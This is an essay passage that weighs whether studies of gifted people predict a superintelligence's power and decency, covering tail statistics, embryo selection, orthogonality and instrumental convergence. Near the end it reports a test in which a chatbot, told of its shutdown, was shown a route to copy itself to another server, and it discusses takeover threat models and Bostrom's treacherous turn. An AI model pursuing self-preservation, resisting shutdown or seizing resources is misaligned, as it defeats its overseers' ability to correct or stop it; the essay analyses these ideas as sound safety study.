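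The same formula predicts ability from the outcome. If the correlation is 0.5, someone in the top 1 in 10,000 on the outcome has an expected ability of 0.5 × 3.72, or +1.86 SDs. That is an IQ of about 128, which roughly one person in 32 reaches. About 1 in 60 of these top achievers would also be in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability. An average IQ of 128 among the very rich or powerful would therefore fit a strong link between ability and success, since a correlation of 0.5 is strong by the standards of psychology.

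The prediction can't simply be reversed to infer ability from the outcome. At a correlation of 0.5, people 3.72 SDs above the mean in ability average 1.86 SDs above it on the outcome. But people 1.86 SDs above the mean on the outcome average only 0.93 SDs above it in ability, an IQ of 114, because most of them have moderate ability and benefited greatly from other factors.

### Why the tails come apart

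Gregory Lewis explains this intuitively in *Why the tails come apart* (2014), a post on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Players in the National Basketball Association average about 6 feet 7 inches, yet many thousands of taller American men don't play in it. The pattern would appear even if extreme height were not a handicap, though Lewis thinks hidden drawbacks of this kind are probably common.

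In Lewis's simplified model, wealth depends equally on two unrelated traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. A population with 10 people at +4 SDs in intelligence will have several hundred at +3. Both groups are average in conscientiousness, so the more intelligent group's combined score is typically one point higher. But the most conscientious of the 10 will probably be at about +1.5 SDs, for a total of 5.5, while the most conscientious of the several hundred will be near +3, for a total of about 6. The richest person is therefore likely to come from the larger group, even though extra intelligence always helps.

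All this assumes normal distributions, which may be wrong for achievements that build on each other. *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart*, a 2026 reply that LessWrong's automatic filter rejected under the site's ban on machine-assisted writing, makes the reasonable point that when success in one field helps a person enter another, extremes can occur together far more often than the normal model predicts. Arnold Schwarzenegger's success as a bodybuilder got him into films, and his fame as an actor helped him become governor of California. Wealth and political power may well reinforce each other in this way, so the formula could underestimate how far a few very able people get.

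### How a small error grows

SMPY's cohorts cover a narrow range of ability. Their cut-offs run from 2.33 standard deviations above the mean for the top 1 in 100 to 3.72 for the top 1 in 10,000. If scores follow the normal curve, the average member of the profoundly gifted cohort would be about 4 standard deviations above the mean. A few members must be further above it, but the SAT's ceiling makes it hard to tell which.

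Predicting beyond that range requires the slope, which is how much the outcome changes with each additional SD of ability. Suppose the true slope could be 0.1 higher or lower than the estimate. The prediction would then be uncertain by 0.1 SDs at one SD beyond the data, 0.3 SDs at three, and a full SD at ten.

An uncertainty of 0.1 is realistic. Ability varies only about a third as much within the top 1 percent as in the whole population, so researchers need about ten times as many people to estimate a slope with the same precision. With 2,000 participants drawn at random from the top 1 percent, the margin of error would be about 0.13. SMPY's age-50 reports cover roughly that many people, and its extra recruits from the top 1 in 10,000 improve the precision somewhat.

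Men's median income, for example, was $150,000 in the top 1 in 100 and $170,000 in the top 1 in 10,000, in 2017–18 dollars. That is a gap of 13 percent, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. If we assume that each SD of ability multiplies income by the same factor, and that each median is the income of a man exactly at the cut-off, a man at +10 SDs would earn about $300,000, but the margin of error allows anything from $158,000 to $525,000. At +20 SDs, the range is $140,000 to $3.2 million.

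### Curves that agree only inside the data

A larger sample would shrink the margin of error, but it would not show what shape the relation takes outside the range. The table shows three curves that pass exactly through the two medians.

| If each extra SD of ability... | Income at +3 SDs | At +5 SDs | At +10 SDs | At +20 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds the same number of dollars | $160,000 | $188,000 | $260,000 | $404,000 |
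| adds the same percentage | $159,000 | $191,000 | $299,000 | $736,000 |
| adds less and less, up to a limit of $180,000 | $162,000 | $176,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 |

At +3 SDs, where SMPY has many participants, the curves differ by at most $3,000, much less than the margin of error. At +20 SDs, the highest prediction is four times the lowest. A curve that peaks just above +4 SDs and then falls would fit the two medians equally well. The ratings of managers peaked at an IQ of about 120, so a relation between intelligence and an outcome can change direction. If another relation did so beyond the profoundly gifted, the change would not appear in SMPY's data.

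The column headings are also doubtful. An IQ is only a rank, so +10 SDs would mean one person in about 10^23, and nobody can say how well such a person would reason. Researchers could measure ability differently, for example by the number of problems someone solves in an hour, but a straight-line relation with IQ might curve sharply on the new scale.

Outcomes can also become ambiguous at the extremes. Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, gives the example of happiness, which combines pleasant emotions, satisfaction and a sense of meaning. These usually go together but can diverge in extreme cases, so people who agree about ordinary cases may disagree about who is happiest. Decency could become ambiguous in the same way, because honesty, obedience and concern for others are different things.

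### What zero cases in 330 people can rule out

The absence of certain people, such as tyrants or mass murderers, is sometimes the most striking result of a survey of gifted people. Statisticians can judge such an absence with the rule of three. If a trait doesn't appear in a random sample of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

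The rule estimates how common a trait could be and still be missed in a sample. If a share p of people have the trait, the chance that none of n people have it is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 ÷ n. For the roughly 330 people in SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort at age 50, this gives the 0.9 percent limit mentioned earlier. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a sample of that size would contain no cases 72 percent of the time.

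At a rate of 0.9 percent, roughly 300 of the about 33,000 people in the United States who are in the top 1 in 10,000 could have the trait. Researchers would need a sample of 30,000, or nearly all the profoundly gifted people in the country, to lower the limit to 1 in 10,000. The rule also assumes a random sample, but almost a third of SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort did not respond to the survey at age 50.

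Such a limit applies only to people like those in the sample. Even if a survey of every profoundly gifted person alive established the exact rate among them, the rate at 10 standard deviations above the mean would still be unknown.

### Patterns within and between groups

A pattern may also fail to extend to a different group because two traits can be related one way within each group and the opposite way across groups. Suppose one college admits students with a combined SAT score of 1,000, and another admits students with 1,400. Three students at the first college have math and verbal scores of 400 and 600, 500 and 500, and 600 and 400. Three at the second have scores of 600 and 800, 700 and 700, and 800 and 600.

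Within each college, every additional 100 points in mathematics goes with 100 fewer in verbal reasoning. Someone who knew only the first college's scores would predict a verbal score of 300 for a student with 700 in mathematics. But the average student at the second college has 700 in both, because the college with the higher average in mathematics also has the higher average in verbal reasoning.

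The colleges created the negative relation by choosing students on their total score. A reader's comment on *Why the tails come apart* reports this pattern in American schools. SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort probably shows a similar pattern, since anyone who missed the mathematical cut-off needed a high verbal score to qualify. A trade-off between two talents in such a group may therefore result more from the entry rule than from how minds work.

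Extending a pattern from one kind of animal to another can be even more misleading. Large dogs tend to die younger than small ones, and a Chihuahua typically outlives a Great Dane by several years. Horses weigh about 500 kilograms and often live to 25 or more, although extending the trend among dogs would imply that an animal weighing 200 kilograms could not live at all. The trend among dogs comes from breeding one species into different sizes, while horses differ from dogs in many other ways that affect lifespan.

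A pattern among gifted people can be extended with some confidence to people who differ from them only in ability, but with less confidence the more the two groups differ in other ways.

### Embryo selection and gene editing

Extending the pattern to people whom scientists had made more intelligent would be the smallest step beyond the data. The physicist Stephen Hsu, one of the most optimistic about how far such enhancement could go, argued in 2014 that intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with small effects that mostly add up, and that a person with the favorable version of every one might be about 100 SDs above average. Coin tosses show how such a number arises. In 10,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 5,000 and the SD is 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 SDs above average. The calculation shows that only a tiny fraction of the possible genetic combinations has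 ever occurred, but not that the effects would keep adding up so far above average. Hsu himself doubted that IQ scores mean anything in that range.

*How to make superbabies* (GeneSmith, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives more modest figures. Parents using in vitro fertilization can already have their embryos genetically tested and choose the one with the highest predicted IQ. The expected gain over the parents' average is about 2 points with 2 embryos, 6 with 10, 10.5 with 100 and only 12 with 500. The gain flattens because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. Editing genes directly avoids this limit, and the post puts the gain from 500 edits at about 50 points.

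Those 50 points may be an overestimate. One commenter objected that genetic studies often exaggerate the effects of variants on ability, because parents who pass on a favorable variant also tend to provide a favorable home. Comparing siblings removes much of this bias. Another commenter questioned the post's main example of how far selection can go, chickens that breeders have made about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors. The commenter suggested that evolution may already have made the easy gains in human intelligence, but not in chicken size. One reply was that people would then be unlikely to vary so much in intelligence. GeneSmith also noted that breeders could check their results over many generations, and advised against going much beyond natural human variation at first.

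Whether such people would be safe and wise is a separate question. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), makes the case for it as a way to reduce the existential risk ("X-risk") that artificial intelligence destroys humanity. One of his arguments uses the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped devise. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the best, so more intelligence would probably help.

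Benson-Tilsen also argues that judgment and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so more intelligent people should be better at them, and that more intelligent people see dangers sooner. Someone who understands exponential growth well, for example, will take the first thousand cases of an epidemic seriously. The experiments with repeated games support the claim about foresight, but foresight is equally useful to someone with bad aims.

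In the companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen collected every plausible reason to fear the opposite, without endorsing all of them. Raising IQ alone could make people more capable but no wiser, like a three-year-old with an adult's strength. People used to being the cleverest in the room might become overconfident. Parents who chose the technology might be unusually reckless or ideological, and raise their children accordingly. Benson-Tilsen also answered the reversal test by arguing that today's level of intelligence could be close to the best because laws, schools and customs have adapted to people as they are.

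One commenter argued that existing evidence shows intelligence does little for strategic judgment. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have IQs above 145 and said that almost none of them work on the dangers of artificial intelligence; the mathematician Terence Tao, for example, does not. Even if the danger is as great as the commenter believes, the argument is weak, because almost nobody with an IQ of 100 works on it either, and the comment doesn't compare the two rates.

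*Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues from similarity that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and that the smartest humans already share our basic prosocial motives. It calls a power grab a reasonable worry but says the problem should be manageable if the people are visibly altruistic to begin with, become more intelligent only slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

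That similarity is a sound reason to apply the findings about gifted people, at least for small changes. A child from a selected embryo is one the parents could have had anyway, with an ordinary childhood and ordinary needs. Fifty extra points for a child of average parents would mean an IQ of 150, still within the range SMPY has studied. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* aims for many people 7 SDs above average, a level only about one person in a trillion would reach naturally, and treats going further as an unnecessary risk. Even 7 SDs is only about 3 beyond the average member of SMPY's profoundly gifted cohort, so an error of 0.1 in the slope would put a prediction off by 0.3 SDs.

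Other assumptions are less certain. The formula r × x predicts outcomes for people who already have high ability, but raising someone's ability would change an outcome only to the extent that ability causes it. An extra 9 IQ points is 0.6 SDs, so at a correlation of 0.3 it should raise an outcome by 0.18 SDs if the whole relation is causal, and by 0.09 SDs if half of it is. The link between ability and violent crime is weaker when Swedish brothers are compared with each other, which suggests that some of it is not causal. Editing might also change interests or temperament along with intelligence.

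The gifted people in these studies were also rare, and lived under laws and customs made by and for people of ordinary ability. Millions of enhanced people would change that environment. Some effects could be good, since Hollingworth's loneliest children mainly lacked companions of similar ability. But a large group might be better at escaping other people's control, and SMPY's data don't show how such a group would behave.

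Researchers could at least test this extrapolation in small steps, by following children selected for a few extra IQ points before anyone attempted more. That would be slow, since a child enhanced today would not be a working researcher for at least 20 to 25 years, according to a reader's comment on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

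## The argument that gifted people rarely rule, so neither would a superintelligence

Genetically enhanced people would still have human bodies, needs and childhoods. A superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would differ from gifted people in many ways besides ability. Some writers still use gifted people as evidence that such a mind would not dominate the world. In full, the argument runs:

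1. Very able people gain little extra power from their ability.
2. The same relation holds for minds far more able than any human.
3. A superintelligence would therefore not come to dominate the world through its intelligence.

### Who has made the argument

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras neural-network library, came closest to making the full argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He was arguing against the idea that a machine slightly cleverer than people would keep redesigning itself until it far surpassed them. If the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, he wrote, people with extremely high IQs "would take over the world". They don't, so he concluded that ability depends heavily on a person's body, upbringing, tools and culture. He expected an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body today, to achieve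 about as much as a clever person. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted these passages and answered them one by one in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued mostly by anecdote that great intelligence does not guarantee power over others. He said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing *World of Warcraft*. He also said that Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a war against emus in the 1930s.

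Katja Grace argued this more carefully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She cited estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. She also pointed out that politicians are only somewhat brighter than other people, that Mensa, a society for people in the top 2 percent, is not a major force in the world, and that elephants do not rule gnats. But Grace was listing gaps in the case for alarm, and she still thought it reasonable to worry that AI could destroy humanity.

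The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, wrote that "the physicists are not running the world". In his view, people become powerful mainly because others trust them or accept their authority. He still expects AI to become powerful, but through automated companies outcompeting everyone else in the ordinary way rather than a single AI outthinking everyone.

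### Few powerful posts and many gifted people

Most gifted people hold little power, but this would be true even if ability alone determined who held it. The United States has about 33,000 profoundly gifted people, those in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability, and 535 voting members of Congress. If every member were profoundly gifted, more than 98 percent of the group would still be outside Congress. A fairer test is how much ability raises a person's chances of gaining power. The Swedish results for politicians and chief executives suggest that it raises them considerably, at least up to a level well above average.

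Many able people also don't want power. Cegłowski's roommate evidently didn't, and many of SMPY's scientists valued discovery more than influence. Cegłowski used the roommate to question instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The roommate is a fair counterexample to the claim that every clever agent seeks power, but isn't evidence of how much power a clever agent could gain if it tried.

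Grace adds that taking over the world is a hopeless way to pursue most human goals because it is so difficult. For example, she wants a good romance, and conquering the world would be a very laborious way to get one. This reasoning applies to a superintelligence only if it too would find conquest difficult, which is the point in dispute.

The argument also uses "intelligence" in two senses. The evidence about gifted people concerns scores on reasoning tests, but a superintelligence would, by definition, also surpass the best humans at persuading, negotiating and planning. Patel recognizes this problem, writing that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived, and if it means abstract reasoning, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. He adds that AI companies train their systems on tasks such as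 coding, which have little to do with gaining power. That is a reason to doubt that the next few systems will be politically gifted, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which would be better than people at politics too.

### The range of possible minds

The step from gifted people to superintelligence is an enormous extrapolation, so even a small error in the slope would matter a great deal.

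Yudkowsky's main objection is that humans are too similar for their differences to show what other minds could do. He compares them to cars of the same make and model with slightly different engine sizes. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. It probably had no complex new machinery either, because natural selection can't easily build up complex abilities that only a few people have. If a mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about 1 person in 1,000 (0.5^10) would have all ten, and that person's children would usually lose the combination.

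Nick Bostrom made a similar point in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a Goodreads reviewer's summary, readers should imagine the gap between a human and a mouse, not between Einstein and an ordinary person. Cegłowski, though a critic, illustrates the underlying idea well in Idle Words with the example that someone who had seen only animals might think nothing could outrun a cheetah, because evolution never produced a motorcycle.

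The mathematician John von Neumann was famous for how fast he could think. His career would probably have looked much the same whether or not a mind like his, but a million times faster, would be enormously powerful. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that we can learn little about superintelligence from the careers of geniuses.

The fact that gifted people rarely rule is slight evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't either. If they did run the world, we would have more reason to expect a superintelligence to do so, so the fact that they don't must lower that expectation a little. For example, suppose the chance of seeing gifted people with limited power is 80 percent if superintelligence brings dominance and 95 percent if it does not. Someone who initially thought dominance was as likely as not should then lower its probability from 50 to about 46 percent.

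Grace uses chess to dispute the claim that humans are nearly identical in ability. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, she puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points. The gap between amateurs and a player making random moves may be anywhere from 400 to 2,800. By this measure, the human range is large compared with the gap below it. Computers also took roughly four decades to cross the human range, from amateur play in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997.

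This is a good objection to the idea that a machine would go from dull to brilliant overnight. But chess ratings reflect practice as well as talent, and we can't infer how far skill extends above human play from how far it extends below. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with only the rules and became far stronger than any human after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky uses this to show that the best human performance is not a general limit. Go is an unusually favorable case, though, because a program can practice by playing millions of games against itself, which isn't possible for a task like winning an election.

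### Chimpanzees, culture and numbers

Yudkowsky also compares humans with chimpanzees. Humans have walked on the Moon, but even the smartest chimpanzees have never built a rocket. Anyone who studied only chimpanzees and noticed that the cleverest ones lived much like the rest would be wrong to conclude that greater intelligence brings little power.

Grace replies that individual intelligence isn't what made humans powerful. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is far more powerful because he benefits from what millions of other people have discovered and built. Even brilliant people add little to this on their own. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Cegłowski similarly argues that Intel's best chip designers,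 if stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a microchip again.

Culture and numbers are clearly a large part of the explanation, but they depend on brains too. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, and none learned to speak. Having more people also helps less when they combine their thinking badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a single game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong players.

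The chimpanzee comparison refutes a general rule that differences within a species show what other minds can do. It doesn't establish that a superintelligence would dominate humans as humans dominate chimpanzees, because that would also be an extrapolation, from a single case. Humans differ from chimpanzees in their hands, voices and lifespans as well as their intelligence. Grace notes that the crucial change in human brains may have been an improvement in communication, and AI developers might not find an equally powerful improvement just above the human level.

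Cegłowski's animal examples are also weak evidence that a superintelligence wouldn't rule, because a more intelligent species can lose many contests and still have far more control overall. Hawking might have failed to get a cat into a carrier, but humans decide where most pet cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. The Australian army gave up trying to cull emus in 1932, but within a few years bounty hunters had killed tens of thousands of them.

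### What AI systems have and gifted people lack

AI systems also have several advantages that no gifted person has had:

- **Copying.** Profoundly gifted children are rare and take two decades to grow up. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as its computers can handle.
- **Speed.** Electronic circuits switch far faster than brain cells fire. This doesn't speed up everything, since experiments still take time. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, their field might advance only fifty times faster.
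- **Shared memory.** Every human has to learn arithmetic from the beginning. A new copy of an AI system starts with everything the original had learned in training.
- **Coordinated work.** People spend much of their time in organizations explaining, bargaining and checking up on each other. According to Hogarth, in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, Bostrom thinks that digital agents could do this more cheaply, so that firms or nations of machines could grow much larger than human ones.

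If these advantages are real, a better comparison for a superintelligence would be a society of able people. Patel himself points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that IQ correlates only modestly with individuals' incomes but strongly with the success of nations. The national figures are shaky, and wealth pays for the schools and nutrition that raise test scores, so ability probably explains only part of that correlation. But a correlation can be much weaker within groups than between them, and a thousand cooperating copies of an AI may be more like a small nation than like one gifted employee.

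Grace points out that AI systems also lack things that powerful people have. They can't vote or own property, nobody has to pay them, and many people don't trust them. If companies sell what AI systems produce, the companies' owners get the profits. Gifted people start with legal rights and the chance to make allies, so in this respect, relying on their record could lead us to overestimate how powerful AI systems would be.

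### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026 OpenAI had a very large number of copies of its AI agents work together to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

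OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all of them had worked throughout, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, or about three per agent per hour. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or well over a thousand words per minute each.

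The programmer Simon Willison estimated that OpenAI's work on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public prices of a weaker model. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million. By comparison, no one has ever had 10,000 profoundly gifted people work on the same problem for four days, and people in such a group would have struggled to read each other's messages.

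The agents had help from OpenAI's staff, who chose the problem and assigned different versions of it to different groups. The staff moved more agents onto it after nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. They also used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which included a great deal of human mathematics.

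Human researchers may have contributed in another way. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had pursued a direction it learned about from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says a rumor about the two prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was released.

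This case is strong evidence that AI systems can combine their efforts in ways that gifted people can't, but much weaker evidence about whether they would gain power. The agents solved a problem OpenAI had given them, using OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI decided what to do with the result. As Grace would expect, they drew on knowledge humans had built up, and the benefits went to their owner.

### Returns without limit

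SMPY found no threshold above which ability stops helping, but its evidence extends only to around the top 1 in 10,000. Concluding from it that the benefits of intelligence must continue without limit would be the opposite mistake.

A commenter on Grace's post comes close to this mistake by suggesting that most very high earners probably have IQs above 130, and that an AI slightly more intelligent than the best human might produce a stream of disruptive discoveries. But in the Finnish data, most men in the top 1 percent of earners scored below 130. The commenter may be right about far rarer fortunes, but nobody has the test scores to check.

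Many of the outcomes in these studies also depend on being better than competitors. A university with one professorship will appoint one person, whether the applicants have IQs of 130 or 160. SMPY can therefore show that the abler applicant tends to win, but not that raising everyone's ability would create more professorships. Elections and lawsuits also depend on relative ability. Grace imagines that if superhuman prosecutors faced superhuman defense lawyers, verdicts would be much the same as before. But if only one side had such a lawyer, that side could gain a great deal.

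Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the atmosphere is chaotic. Even people who are very worried about AI accept such limits. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* agrees with a critic that some systems are too complex to predict without running them, and that some knowledge exists only in institutions and people's heads, but argues that a superintelligence could be dangerous without knowing everything.

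### What each side may infer

Skeptics can reasonably infer from the careers of gifted people that a single AI of similar ability, without money, allies or legal rights, would be unlikely to take over a country just by being clever. They can also reject any argument that equates intelligence with power. But they can't use those careers to predict what thousands of fast, cooperating copies would do, or a mind as good at politics as at mathematics.

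People who expect a superintelligence to dominate can treat the shortage of gifted rulers as very weak evidence against their view. But they still need separate evidence that such a system would seek power and could get it. Some of that evidence would have to be about people's decisions, such as whether companies let AI systems manage money, hire staff and sign contracts without a person checking.

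## The argument that gifted people are mostly decent, so a superintelligence would be

Even a superintelligence that could take over the world might not want to. Some people find it reassuring that most gifted people hold jobs, raise families and leave their neighbors in peace. In full, the argument runs:

1. Very able people are no more domineering than others, and somewhat more cooperative.
2. Their ability is what makes them so.
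3. Ability would have the same effect in a mind without human motives.
4. A superintelligence would therefore be at least as decent as gifted people are.

As far as psychologists can tell, the claim that gifted people are mostly decent is roughly right. Intelligence has almost no correlation with manipulative personality traits, people with higher intelligence scores cooperated more in long repeated games, and profoundly gifted people gave ordinary answers about what makes life worth living. There is much weaker support for the claims that intelligence causes this decency and that the same would be true of non-human minds.

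### Pinker and LeCun on the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun have argued that intelligent machines would have no urge to rule. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), Pinker defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and wrote that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself". He attributed the aims of despots and serial killers to natural selection in one species of primate rather than to intelligence.

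LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They wrote that intelligence, like horns, helps animals survive but doesn't create a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants, for example, are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. They argued that AI systems did not evolve and so have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one.

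LeCun has also cited gifted people, telling the *Financial Times*, according to CoinGeek, that if the smartest humans wanted to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful. But scientists could have wanted power without getting it. Better evidence that Einstein didn't want it is that he declined the presidency of Israel when its government offered it to him in 1952.

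If Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence and goals are separate, a machine's intelligence is no reason to expect it to be either domineering or kind. Their view is a good answer to anyone who assumes every very clever machine would want to rule, but it doesn't support the argument from gifted people's decency. It also conflicts with the premise that ability makes people cooperative.

Pinker and LeCun base their optimism on engineering instead. Pinker expected engineers to build in safeguards, as they do for cars and table saws, and to have plenty of time to learn from mistakes because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". That description no longer fits, since AI agents can now solve a famous mathematical problem in four days. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun still expected scientists to direct AI systems more intelligent than themselves, saying "we will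 still be their boss".

### Why able people cooperate

Gifted people could be decent for reasons that have little to do with their ability. Suppose a good home raises both test scores and honesty, and home quality correlates at 0.4 with each. Ability and honesty would then correlate at 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) even if neither affected the other. That is more than twice the size of the correlation between intelligence and psychopathy.

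Gifted people's circumstances probably explain part of the evidence that they are mostly decent. Terman's gifted children came from more comfortable homes than the children he compared them with, and the link between ability and violent crime was only about half as strong when Swedish brothers were compared with each other. Able adults also tend to have good salaries and reputations to lose. An AI system has no parents and may have no career to protect, so any decency that comes from those things would not carry over.

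Ability seems to cause some cooperation, but much of that cooperation looks strategic. In the repeated game described earlier, with a 75 percent chance of another round, a selfish player can expect 192 points from cooperating steadily but only 125 from betraying the partner, because the partner then defects too.

Now suppose the player could earn 48 points a round without the partner. Betraying the partner would bring 50 points immediately and an expected 144 later, 194 in total, so a selfish player would do it. The player is as intelligent and patient as before but no longer needs the partner.

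Even the most gifted people depend on others for food, medicine and company, so studies of them can't show how they would behave if they didn't need anyone. A superintelligence that controlled its own factories and power stations might not need people. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine that treats people well only because this serves its goal. If destroying humanity came to serve that goal better, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

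### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Gifted people are decent largely because people in general are. The correlations show that gifted people differ little from the human average, but they don't explain why the average person is decent. Much of the reason must be that humans evolved to live in groups and raise children together. A mind without that history could have a very different character to begin with, and if intelligence has almost no effect on character, making that mind more intelligent wouldn't make it kinder.

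Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals, which is useful whatever the goal is. An AI's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi.

He allows some exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But like Yudkowsky, he thinks all human minds are close together in the range of possible minds, even those of people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill.

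A machine that only wanted to calculate pi might sound harmless. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why it might not be. He lists five means that would serve almost any final goal:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that no longer exists usually can't work toward its goal.
- **Keeping its final goals.** If its goals changed, its future self would work toward something else.
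- **Greater intelligence.** Better reasoning usually leads to better plans.
- **Better technology.** More efficient tools achieve more with the same materials.
- **More resources.** Energy and matter can serve almost any purpose, including running more computers to calculate pi.

Pinker and LeCun are right that a machine need not want status as primates do. The main gap in their argument is that it could still take over a power station because it needed the electricity for some other goal.

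Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, reasons as Bostrom does. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), he argued that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set its own subgoals will see a need to survive. His example was less convincing. He concluded that chatbots "want to survive like we do" from a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy no matter what, then gave it an email announcing its shutdown and explaining how it might copy itself to another server. Because the researchers supplied the goal, the threat and the escape route, the test can illustrate instrumental convergence but is poor evidence of a spontaneous wish to survive.

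Bostrom acknowledges that instrumental convergence also has limits. Extra resources may not be worth what an agent must give up to get them, and rivals of similar strength may already hold them. An agent might even change its own final goals, for example so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. How strongly the thesis applies to a particular AI therefore depends on the AI's goals and abilities and on which other agents are present.

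### Whether better reasoning improves morals

Defenders of the decency argument can reply that reasoning also improves people's goals. The philosopher Peter Singer describes an "escalator of reason" that leads people to care about an ever wider circle of others. People who demand fair treatment for themselves find it hard to explain why others don't deserve the same. Steven Pinker used the idea in his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* to help explain the long decline in violence, and it later came up in *There's nothing mystical about the idea*, Quillette's interview with him.

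This probably improves people's morals to some extent. But people already care about somebody, if only themselves and their families, and they have to justify their behavior to others whose help they need. A machine that cared only about pi could follow every step of Singer's reasoning and still not care about anyone. Pinker can consistently believe in the escalator and also that intelligence is separate from goals, as long as reason extends existing concern rather than creating it.

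Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, have a stronger reply. They can argue that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, much as it discovers mathematical ones, and act on them. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends such an argument. Its author thinks moral realism is about 85 percent likely to be true and accepts that the argument fails without it.

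Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that the argument needs two claims besides moral realism. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn the moral truth, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all three are true at 34 percent.

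Even then, the moral truth might be bad for humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a universe in which the right thing to do is create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence might then have moral reasons to turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure.

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual case for alarm uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that people could not control a superintelligence is about general intelligence, a greater form of human-like intelligence that includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. If the senses differ, the two claims can't be combined to show that superintelligence is dangerous.

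Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman Go program. According to the usual warnings, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it couldn't also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go.

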